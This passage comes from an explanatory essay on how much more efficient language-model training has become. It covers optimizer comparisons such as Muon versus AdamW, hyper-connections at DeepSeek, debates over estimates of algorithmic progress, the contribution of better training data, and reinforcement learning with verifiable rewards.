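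A second comparison, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), tested models with up to 720 million parameters and also found that the advantage of matrix-based optimizers shrank with scale. But it ranked the optimizers differently, placing two others ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues suggest that the rankings differ mainly because this comparison used smaller batches. A batch is the amount of text a model processes before each update to its parameters.

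Later work showed that speed-ups need not shrink as models grow. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that researchers had been choosing the wrong settings for larger models. They worked out how the learning rate and weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, should change with model size. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer kept a speed-up of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, whereas incorrect rules made the speed-up quickly vanish.

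*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the first benchmark, introduced another remedy called Hyperball. It fixes the overall size of each parameter matrix so that the optimizer changes only its direction. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20 to 30% faster than AdamW, while ordinary Muon was only about 10% faster. At 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball reached a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, that is equivalent to roughly doubling the compute, but the formula was fitted to results from different text. The team also chose the settings for both runs by hand, so part of the difference may again be due to tuning.

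*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) combines Hyperball with rules for adjusting the learning rate to model size and the amount of data. The combination's compute multiplier over a strong Muon baseline grew steadily with scale and reached 1.58 at 6 × 10^21 FLOP. Six months earlier, the best evidence had suggested that such gains shrink with scale.

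The largest direct comparison comes from NVIDIA. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion parameters, including a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. Muon and SOAP consistently reached a lower loss than AdamW. This is evidence against the prediction that Muon would fall behind, although the models and batch sizes differed from those behind the prediction.

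The improvements were modest. On the 30-billion-parameter model, with equal batch sizes, Muon raised the MMLU score from 73.4% to 73.7%. Muon and SOAP had a clearer advantage with very large batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW's results got worse. Large batches let more chips work in parallel, so they shorten training without reducing the amount of arithmetic.

Whether Muon is better also depends on the resource being measured and the goal. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW in all 20 comparisons with equal data. AdamW still took less time to train language models, because Muon's own calculations took more than half of the training time. Those models were small, and Wen and colleagues put the extra computation at under 10% with a good implementation. But in *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), the overhead partly or fully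 cancelled Muon's advantage in image-generating models of up to 15 billion parameters.

Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that when pretraining used enough data, models pretrained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning on specific tasks than those pretrained with Muon. Larger models reached this point with fewer tokens per parameter. An optimizer can therefore reach a lower pretraining loss and still produce a worse model after fine-tuning. Developers have nonetheless adopted Muon, and according to NVIDIA they used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-5, two of the leading open models.

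### Why published gains disappear

The best-documented reason that published improvements shrink in controlled tests is a weakly tuned baseline. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, changed how Muon's weight decay varies during training and reached the same loss 30% faster than ordinary Muon with identical settings. But identical settings can suit one method better than the other. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) found that tuning just the product of learning rate and weight decay in ordinary Muon gave almost all of the benefit, and that comparing the methods at identical settings had overstated the gain about tenfold. The small remaining gain grew with model size, but the evidence comes from only three sizes, the largest with 15 million active parameters.

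Tuning matters so much because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute. A slightly wrong learning rate in the baseline can therefore make a useless method look like a major advance.

Selective publication makes this worse. Suppose 19 teams each tested a different useless change once, with as much noise as in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. On average, the luckiest team would see a gain of about 0.4 points. That team would be the most likely to write a paper, and anyone who repeated the test would probably not reproduce the gain.

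Gains can also depend on a quirk of one codebase. The inventors of the optimizer Sophia tuned AdamW's learning rate carefully and still reported a twofold speed-up over it. But Wen and colleagues found that the code the Sophia team used did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than normal. With properly shuffled text, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below half a billion parameters.

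Real gains don't always add up when methods are combined. In Zhao and colleagues' smaller models, QK-Norm added 0.5 points and Selective Attention added 0.4, but the two together added only 0.2. These differences are close to the noise, so they are weak evidence by themselves. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that at 1.2 billion parameters, the optimizer Muon was barely faster than NAdamW, a small refinement of AdamW. If two methods fix the same weakness, a developer who already uses one has little to gain from the other.

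Some effects fade as models grow. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* reports shrinking gains from Gated Attention, which adds an adjustable filter to the output of attention, although it still made training more stable. The paper also reports that at the largest scale tested, ordinary models would need 3.38 times as much compute to match mixture-of-experts models. Small tests can therefore lead researchers to adopt methods that stop working in larger models, or to reject methods that would have been valuable there.

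### How hyper-connections succeeded at DeepSeek

Hyper-connections did badly in Zhao and colleagues' test, but a stabilised form has since worked in one of the largest open models. In an ordinary Transformer, each layer adds its output to a running signal that otherwise passes through unchanged. This is called a residual connection, and it helps to keep training stable. Hyper-connections replace the single signal with several parallel ones and learn how to mix them between layers:

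new signals = M × old signals + layer output

Each layer multiplies the signals by a mixing matrix, M. Over many layers these matrices multiply together, and nothing stops their product from becoming very large. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured amplification of up to about 3,000 times in a 27-billion-parameter model at DeepSeek, and the model's training became unstable.

DeepSeek's solution was to allow only mixing matrices with no negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to 1. Such a matrix can only average the signals, and the product of any number of them has the same property. The method enforces this rule approximately, and it reduced the largest amplification to about 1.6. The stabilised model's loss was 0.021 lower than an ordinary model's, and it scored 63.4% on MMLU, compared with 59.0%, but it took 6.7% longer to train. The advantage was only slightly smaller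 at 27 billion parameters than at 3 billion. At Gopher's scale, a reduction in loss of this size corresponded to a compute multiplier of about 2. The multiplier is lower in a smaller run, where more reducible loss remains.

DeepSeek then used the method, together with Muon, to train a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 33 trillion tokens (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). The model has 49 billion parameters active per token, so training took about 10^25 FLOP, half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Hyper-connections did not prevent the model from training, but DeepSeek did not publish a matching run without them, so nobody outside the company can tell how much they helped at that scale.

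Zhao and colleagues got the opposite result with a different design. They could not access the input of each layer in their code, so they built a simplified version with a second signal path but no mixing matrix. When Xie and colleagues tested the components of hyper-connections separately, the mixing matrix alone accounted for 0.022 of the total loss reduction of 0.027, so the Tencent test omitted the source of most of the improvement. Zhao and colleagues disclose the simplification, but they also state that DeepSeek-V3 used hyper-connections, which DeepSeek's own report presents as new in V4.

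### How far the failures support near-optimality

Even if dozens of modifications fail, Zhao and colleagues' experiment can't establish that the Transformer is close to the best possible design, because they tested every modification with the same settings, which were conventional for the baseline. They defend this by pointing to the 2021 test, in which Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design and 23 still fell short. But that is a single example, and the optimizer studies show that tuning can change a result completely.

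The models also handled only 1,024 tokens at a time, which hides any improvement designed for long texts. For example, the attention mechanism in *DeepSeek-V4* compares far fewer tokens. With a context of a million tokens, the model uses only 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, even though it has more active parameters. A test with short texts would miss most of that saving.

The selection of methods matters even more. The 19 modifications cover several categories but exclude alternatives to the Transformer. The study also could not test the most successful ideas of earlier years as improvements, because its baseline already contained them. SwiGLU was one of the few successful modifications in 2021, and by 2026 it was part of the standard design, along with RMSNorm and rotary embeddings (a better way of encoding each token's position). Once an idea works reliably, developers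 adopt it, and it becomes part of the next study's baseline. A list of modifications that have not become standard therefore contains a large share of failures, however much progress the field is making.

Near-optimality is also a claim about the best available method, not the average one. The 19 modifications lowered the score by 1.4 points on average, mainly because a few lowered it drastically. The median modification raised it by 0.2 points, and the best raised it by 0.9. A developer can discard the failures and keep whatever works, so the average is almost no guide to how far a good developer could get.

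The results for optimizers are better evidence of a limit, because researchers tuned both AdamW and its rivals and tried many different ideas. In most careful comparisons, the best rivals are 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the improved versions of Muon are somewhat faster still. AdamW was therefore not within a factor of 1.2 of optimal, but it may have been within a factor of 3, at least compared with the optimizers found so far.

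Changing the architecture helped more than changing the optimizer. At 6 × 10^21 FLOP, the mixture of experts gave a 3.38-fold gain and the better optimizer a 1.58-fold gain, or about 5.3-fold together, over an ordinary Transformer trained with Muon. Narang and colleagues had already found in 2021 that mixture-of-experts models did better. Their main result, that most modifications fail, did not show that the Transformer had reached its limit, because one of the most valuable improvements was among the few that passed.

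## How much more efficient training algorithms have become

Tests of single changes mostly find compute multipliers between 1 and 3, but studies of the field's history find far larger gains. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is almost a threefold improvement every year. It extrapolates this to a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, which matches the uncertainty in Ho and colleagues' estimate.

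If training methods really became 22,000 times more efficient in nine years, they could be near-optimal today only if progress had stopped rather suddenly. The figure is open to doubt, though, because it amounts to more than 14 doublings, and nobody has listed 14 changes that each halved the compute needed.

### How Ho and colleagues fitted the trend

Ho and colleagues worked mainly from published results. They collected 231 language models for which they knew the size, the amount of training data, the publication date and the perplexity on one of three standard test texts. They then adapted the Chinchilla formula so that each parameter and each token became more valuable with every passing year:

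N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. If a 2022 model has a lower loss than a 2018 model of the same size trained on the same amount of data, the formula expresses the difference as the extra parameters and tokens the 2018 model would have needed to match it. Because C ≈ 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate a + b, and the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every ln 2/(a + b) years.

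Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and checked how well each one predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, the ends of that interval imply total gains of about 17-million-fold and 190-fold. In the later conference version, they widened the range to between 2 and 22 months.

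Ho and colleagues estimated the Transformer's own compute multiplier at about 7, with an interval from 3 to 46. That equals only about two years of progress at the average rate and leaves a factor of 3,000 for everything else that researchers changed. Yet no two models in their data differed in efficiency by even 10,000-fold, let alone 22,000-fold. They also warned that their extrapolation ignores scale-dependent improvements.

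The main difficulty is separating the effect of time from the effect of scale, because later models are usually also larger. Ho and colleagues tried versions of the formula in which the exponents changed over the years, making the loss curve steeper. These fitted almost as well as their preferred version. It is therefore impossible to tell from the data whether progress came from a steady stream of new methods or from a few methods that become more valuable as training runs grow.

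A simpler approach is to pick a level of performance and track the compute needed to reach it each year, but the measured rate of progress depends heavily on the level chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), which introduced the method that Ho and colleagues adapted, the compute needed halved every 7.7 months for an image classifier with 60% accuracy and about every three weeks for one with 88%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applied both approaches to benchmark scores and also got a very wide range of estimates. It had too few early models of different sizes to test for scale dependence.

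### Whitfill's objection

The fitted formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) points out that this is false and could badly distort the result. Developers know how good their methods are when they decide how much data to use, so method quality and the amount of data are probably related.

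To see the effect, suppose that loss depends only on data and that there is no irreducible loss. Then

ln L = constant − β ln D − g(Y − Y₀) − βε

Here g is the yearly improvement from better methods, and ε measures how far a developer's methods are ahead of the average for that year. The rate of progress is g/β, where β is the value of extra data. Nobody can observe ε, so it goes into the error term. If developers with good methods also use a lot of data, a statistical fit will overestimate β and underestimate the rate of progress. Both biases are reversed if those developers use their good methods to save on data.

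Whitfill tested this on simulated models, using the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' study. True progress in the simulation was 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between the quality of methods and the amount of data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

He also noticed that β is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Taken at face value, this discrepancy would mean that their estimated rate of progress is about nine times too high. The halving time would be six years instead of eight months, and nine years of progress would come to a factor of 3 instead of 22,000.

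A ninefold error is probably too pessimistic, and Whitfill calls it a first-pass estimate. Ho and colleagues left the irreducible loss term out of most versions of their formula, so their exponent describes how total loss falls. Such exponents, like the 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues found, are always smaller than those for reducible loss. Without the term, the yearly improvement g shrinks along with β, and the ratio between them may hardly change. Ho and colleagues report that adding the term made little difference to the halving time. Whitfill's criticism still shows that the true rate could be well above or below their estimate, and that more data of the same kind would not resolve the uncertainty. He recommends experiments instead.

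### Taking the gain apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain experimentally. They started with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

Most components made little difference. SwiGLU gave a multiplier of 1.17 over the function it replaced, and rotary embeddings gave 1.44 over the original way of encoding position. Changing how the learning rate falls during training made a difference of less than 5%. The largest gains, 1.87 each, came from moving the normalisation step to the start of each layer and from using AdamW instead of plain gradient descent.

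The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once to build a "retro" Transformer similar to the 2017 original. Multiplying the results from reverting each component separately predicted a 3.4-fold loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was 1.3-fold. Removing one part from a system designed around it makes that part look more important than it was. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would perform worse than in a Model T.

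Together, the improvements tested in the experiments explained less than a factor of 10. The team then searched the literature for improvements they had not tested. They estimated the gain from mixture-of-experts models at a factor of about 2, and found a claim that poor tokenisation, the splitting of text into tokens, can raise training costs by 68%. These additions also came to less than a factor of 10. Even if all the gains multiplied together in full, they would explain less than a factor of 100, leaving at least a factor of 220 unexplained.

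The explanation they found was that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. They trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer, and reduced the learning rate and other settings to rules that they could apply at every size. These were the runs in which the advantage grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If the advantage follows a power law, its exponent x satisfies

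26/6.3 = 30^x, so x = ln 4.13/ln 30 ≈ 0.42

Extending this to 10^23 FLOP, a hundred million times the smaller run, gives

6.3 × (10^8)^0.42 ≈ 14,000

The slopes of the two loss curves give a similar answer. In a 2026 revision of the paper, the Transformer's reducible loss falls as C^(−0.093) and the LSTM's as C^(−0.067). The compute multiplier therefore grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, and reaches roughly 8,000 at 10^23 FLOP.

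By contrast, the retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093. Improvements to the Transformer since 2017 have mostly shifted the curve without changing its slope. But if this small difference is real, it would double the gain over seven orders of magnitude of compute.

The other large scale-dependent improvement was Chinchilla's correction to the balance between model size and data. Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to compare the best balance with the one Kaplan and colleagues had recommended. They found an efficiency multiplier of only 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP but about 7 at 10^23, because the older recommendation gets steadily worse as compute grows.

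Developers did not follow that advice strictly, though. Following it with Gopher's compute would have meant training a model of about 720 billion parameters on 115 billion tokens, which would have wasted more than 90% of the compute. Gopher actually had less than half as many parameters and more than twice as much data, and Ho and colleagues estimate that Chinchilla's correction reduced the compute frontier models needed by a factor of two to four. Part of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to Chinchilla therefore comes from correcting a larger error than developers actually made.

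At 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the paper's estimate of the frontier in 2025, the total efficiency gain over the LSTM was 21,400-fold. Moving from the LSTM to the Transformer contributed a factor of 846, the Chinchilla correction a factor of nearly 10, and everything else a factor of about 2.5. For 2023, the total gain was 6,930-fold, within about a factor of 3 of the figure the paper set out to explain.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

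The LSTM runs all used less than 10^17 FLOP, so an estimate for 10^23 FLOP extends the trend across six orders of magnitude. Extending the same trend to the scale of Grok 4 gives an almost 500,000-fold advantage, but nobody is going to train an LSTM that large to test this estimate.

Small errors in the slopes make a big difference over such a distance. In the 2026 revision, Gundlach and colleagues lowered their total for 2023 to 3,360 and tested how sensitive it was. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25%, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, gave totals from 485 to 35,860. Changing the gap without fixing that point gave totals from 17 to 2.16 million. Scale-dependent improvements accounted for most of the gain in both cases, but the size of that gain is very uncertain.

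Tuning could also have favoured the Transformer. Researchers have spent years working out how to scale it up, while almost nobody has done the same for the LSTM. Earlier LSTM researchers had recommended dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, but Gundlach and colleagues found that turning it off reduced an LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Changing other settings might narrow the gap further. On the other hand, their models read only 128 tokens at a time, which may have understated the Transformer's advantage because Transformers tend to do better than LSTMs on long passages.

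The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of its size. An earlier study of speech models, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, also found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs. Writing for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, now accepts that scale dependence probably explains much of the trend he measured, but he is reluctant to rely on a single paper with such small experiments.

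### Progress relative to what

Gundlach and colleagues illustrate how much the measured rate of progress depends on the reference method. They imagine a series of identical modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it stays at a constant factor of 2 relative to an ordinary Transformer, so measured progress is zero.

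According to Forethought, holding compute at 10^18 FLOP instead of letting it grow to the 2025 frontier reduces the total efficiency gain from 21,400-fold to about 155-fold, and most of the remaining gain comes from one change, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

The standard way of calculating algorithmic progress doesn't account for this. It treats capability as A × T, where T is training compute, and credits better algorithms with any gain in capability that added compute can't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme alternative in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, so better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. The paper argues that Gundlach and colleagues have conclusively refuted the standard model. Their experiments used models too small to be conclusive, but forecasters who hold compute fixed can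 no longer assume that algorithmic progress would continue at its historical rate.

The 22,000-fold gain is therefore much weaker evidence about whether current methods are near-optimal than it first appears. Most of it may reflect the growing disadvantage of a design that developers abandoned years ago. How much more the Transformer can improve depends on what researchers have added to it since.

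### Rival estimates since the Transformer

Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms have produced less than a tenfold efficiency gain since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction. He attributes a factor of 2 to 3 to mixtures of experts, less than 1.5 to the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and perhaps another 2 to newer ideas such as Muon. The total works out to about 30% a year.

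A forecaster in a 2024 online discussion similarly estimated that methods had become 5 to 20 times as efficient as the original Transformer, also without the Chinchilla correction. His main evidence was that no cheap model had matched Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP and a conventional, well-documented design. If a combination of known methods were 1,000 times as efficient as the original Transformer, somebody should have been able to match Llama with about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, for roughly $300,000. Llama was also close to the best proprietary models of the time, so their developers probably had no large secret advantage. His opponent listed many published improvements that he thought would multiply to more than 1,000, but published gains tend to shrink in controlled tests and overlap when combined.

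In January 2025, Amodei guessed that training algorithms were becoming about 4 times more efficient each year. Over seven years, that rate would produce a 16,000-fold gain, which Byrnes finds impossible to reconcile with what is publicly known about Transformers. A commenter replied that Amodei was describing the current rate, and had cited a 2020 estimate of only 1.68 times a year. Byrnes also suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. For example, a new chip may perform arithmetic faster at lower precision, and engineers then adapt the training method to use it. An outsider would credit the saving to better hardware, while the company might credit it to a better algorithm.

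Anson Ho's own best guess, in an article for Epoch AI, is still higher, at about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. This counts better data and all the compute used in post-training. He admits that such fast progress is hard to reconcile with how little architectures have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model should be nearly a million times as efficient. He thinks better data and scale dependence both help explain the discrepancy, but he isn't sure they are enough.

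The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The paper tracks the least compute any model has used to reach a given benchmark score. A small model can reach such a score with little compute by learning from a larger model's output, but developers need other methods to improve on the best existing models.

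| Estimate | Size | What it compares | Counts better data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Under 10 times in total, 2018 to 2026 | Learning algorithms after the Transformer and Chinchilla | No |
| Forecaster in 2024 | 5 to 20 times in total | Compute for equal perplexity, without Chinchilla | No |
| Ho and colleagues | About 3 times a year, 2012 to 2023 | Compute for equal perplexity, starting before the Transformer | Cannot separate it |
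| Amodei | About 4 times a year in early 2025 | Dollar cost of equal results | Unclear |
| Anson Ho, for Epoch AI | About 10 times a year | Training compute for equal capability | Yes |
| MIRI | About 60 times a year | Least compute for a benchmark score already reached | Yes |

Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Byrnes could be right that learning algorithms improved less than tenfold in eight years, and Anson Ho could also be right that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold every year, if data and post-training account for the rest. Similar estimates can also measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress at about 3 times a year, almost the same as Ho and colleagues, but it measures the cost of running a model after training.

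Some of the disagreement is factual, though. Gundlach and colleagues treat the mixture of experts as a constant factor of 2. Forethought cites one study that found a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and another that found 20 at 10^20, and in both the advantage kept growing with scale. If these results are right, a single improvement to the Transformer could account for Byrnes's entire factor of 10 or more. But the two studies differ widely, and the optimizer experiments found a smaller advantage than either, 3.38-fold at 6 × 10^21 FLOP.

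Outsiders also don't know how much companies have learned but not published. They can infer something from the performance of open models, but unlike Amodei, they haven't seen the internal experiments.

### GPT-2 as a check

These estimates are easier to test on a model that people have rebuilt repeatedly. Nanochat matches GPT-2 at a six-hundredth of the original cost. Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, which leaves a gain of about 100-fold in seven years. A halving time of eight months would have produced a gain of about 1,450-fold. Progress at GPT-2's scale has therefore been much slower than the historical trend, even counting gains from better data. One would expect this if the trend depended on growing training runs.

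Commenters on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* challenged several parts of Byrnes's account, including his suggestion in the first version that more efficient calculation could be worth up to a factor of 20. One commenter collected published figures for the share of chip capacity that large training runs used: 30% for a run on a single chip in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 39% for Llama 4 in 2025. The highest figure on the list was 55%, so utilisation had improved by less than a factor of 2. Byrnes accepted the point and now distinguishes between speeding up one fixed setup, where early gains can be large, and keeping utilisation steady as training runs grow.

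The same commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six innovations, while the field had produced more than 40. DeepSeek and Kimi models use many that the experiments left out, including mixtures with hundreds of small experts, a compressed form of attention and training to predict several tokens at once. A member of Gundlach's team replied that their study stopped in mid-2023, before most of these appeared. That is a fair defence, but it means the results can't show how far methods have improved since. The commenter also probably overstates the missing gains, for example by crediting Muon alone with a factor of 2, when most careful comparisons found 1.1 to 1.4.

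The commenter's last piece of evidence was that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two families of open models from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, with about a tenth of their compute. He took this as a sign that DeepMind had better algorithms than it disclosed. Byrnes answered that Gopher's training text contained about 20 times as much material from books, so the advantage may have come from data.

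The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, gives a cleaner measurement. Contestants train a model of GPT-2's smallest size to a fixed loss as quickly as they can, using the same text and the same eight chips. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), a follow-up by a member of Gundlach's team, estimates how many operations each record took. It treats the total improvement as a measure of progress from 2019 to 2026 because the starting point was a model in the style of GPT-2. The improvement was roughly 30-fold, or 1.6 times a year. Nearly all of it came from doing less arithmetic, while better use of the chips contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

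This is three times Byrnes's upper limit, and it excludes gains from better data. By this measure, people found a learning algorithm more than 10 times as efficient as GPT-2's within seven years. The gains looked similar for a larger model of 350 million parameters, and only slightly smaller at 1.5 billion. But some of the tricks work only for this target, and the competition's founder has said he doesn't expect all of them to scale. For 2019 to 2023, the speedrun's average rate implies a 6.8-fold gain, while Gundlach and colleagues' experiments account for only a 2.85-fold gain. The author suspects that tricks specific to the competition explain some of the difference, but also that the experiments missed real improvements.

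The follow-up also examined an earlier replication from 2024, in which Karpathy trained an equivalent of the largest GPT-2 for $672. Hardware had become about 10 times cheaper since 2019, and Karpathy's run used about a third as many operations, mainly because it used better text and made fewer passes over it. That leaves a factor of about 2 of the cost reduction to be explained by better use of the chips, but the records of the original run are so poor that the true factor could be anywhere from negligible to quite large.

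Nanochat matched GPT-2 for $73, about a ninth of what a 2024 project spent using the same type of chip. The comparison is rough because the two projects matched GPT-2 on different tests, but hardware explains little of such a large drop in two years. Speedrun records have also been falling faster recently. The author thinks training efficiency could improve by several more orders of magnitude before it levels off, particularly if contestants can make larger changes to the architecture.

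## Gains from better data and from new kinds of training

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun all train on the same text and aim for the same loss. AI companies can use better data and train models toward a different goal. Either change could keep AI improving quickly even if algorithms for learning from a fixed body of text were already close to their limit.

### The case for data

According to Epoch AI, the AI researcher Beren Millidge has made the best argument that data drives most progress. In 2025 he argued that forecasters should divide progress into compute, algorithms and data, instead of calling everything except compute "algorithmic". He thought few changes to algorithms in the preceding years had a large effect, with the main exception being reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which also depends heavily on data.

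Millidge's main example is Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its architecture and training setup are almost identical to those of Meta's older Llama 2, but it is far more capable. Millidge attributes this to its training data, which includes large amounts of synthetic data (text written by AI models) on mathematics, programming and exam-style questions. Qwen3 also trained on much more text, though, so part of the improvement comes from more compute. He also points to how much AI developers spend on training data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply it, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from these developers.

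Millidge compares the trend to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the generations. A model that has practised huge numbers of exam-style questions will do better in exams, like a child drilled for years by their parents. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure internet forums from 2008, which no benchmark covers.

If Millidge is right, much of the measured efficiency gain applies only to the skills that developers chose to target. They would have to collect new data for each additional skill, whereas a better learning algorithm would help with every skill. Millidge suggested testing his argument by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. He expected most of the gain to come from the data.

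### Old and new recipes on old and new text

In 2026, researchers ran a similar experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a published model recipe and a public collection of training text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and included that year's known improvements to the architecture, optimizer and training settings. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, is far larger and much more carefully filtered.

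The researchers trained combinations of recipes and text at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, looking for the best model size each time. They couldn't compare losses fairly between models trained on different text, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. Here are the compute multipliers at the largest budget:

| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year |
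|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | 3.7 times | 1.24 times |
| Training text | 12.0 times | 1.51 times |
| Both together | About 15 times | 1.57 times |

Better text therefore saved about three times as much compute as better recipes. Byrnes also guessed that data contributed more than learning algorithms for GPT-2, but by a much smaller margin, with a factor of 8 for data and 5 for algorithms.

The researchers concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. They tested all 49 combinations at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP and found that adding one effect for the recipe and another for the text explained 88% of the variation in scores. But if the compute savings were fully independent, they would multiply to a factor of 44, and the measured total is about 15. Effects on test scores can be additive even when compute savings don't multiply, because the compute needed to gain an extra point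 depends on how quickly scores are rising. Combining separate estimates for data and algorithms could therefore greatly overstate total progress.

The choice of tests also affected the results. Training on the Pile, a later collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and court opinions, gave much worse results than training on OpenWebText. The tests mostly use ordinary English prose, so much of that material probably didn't help. A test of programming or legal knowledge might have put the Pile ahead.

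The largest runs used about one fifty-millionth of the compute estimated for Grok 4, and the balance could be different at Grok 4's scale. Small models have little spare capacity, so the choice of training text matters a great deal for them, while large models can train on more low-quality text without much harm. Large models also need so much text that strict filtering would force developers to repeat the remainder dozens of times, which works less well than using a larger, more mixed collection.

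The experiment probably also undervalues work on model design. The researchers tuned little besides the learning rate, and OLMo-2 does not use a mixture of experts, a design that gave a 3.38-fold gain in a much larger test. They also point out that much research on models makes large runs possible rather than saving compute in small ones. As models and clusters grow, chips run out of memory and training becomes unstable. Millidge similarly argues in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) that anyone can try making a model bigger, but benefiting from it takes very careful engineering.

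Long context windows are a good example. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes explains that long passages originally needed so much memory that chips sat idle nearly all the time. A change to attention in 2019 solved this but made models worse, and later versions recovered most of the lost quality. This experiment limited every model to 2,048 tokens, so it couldn't detect the benefit. Yet models need long contexts to work through hard problems step by step, which the next kind of training teaches them to do.

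### How models learn from checkable answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model produces its own training examples. In a common version, it attempts each problem several times, and a program compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts and gets 4 right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

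If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The method therefore works only if the model already succeeds occasionally. Millidge thinks this is partly why the method became useful only recently, once pretrained models were good enough to get some answers right. *The sample efficiency black hole* describes the process as a way of generating synthetic data. The developer uses compute to search for answers that pass the check, then trains the model to produce more like them.

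### What reinforcement learning added

METR measures how long a human programmer would need for the tasks that a model can complete. According to Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), this time was 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in December 2024. It reached 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last estimate is uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks.

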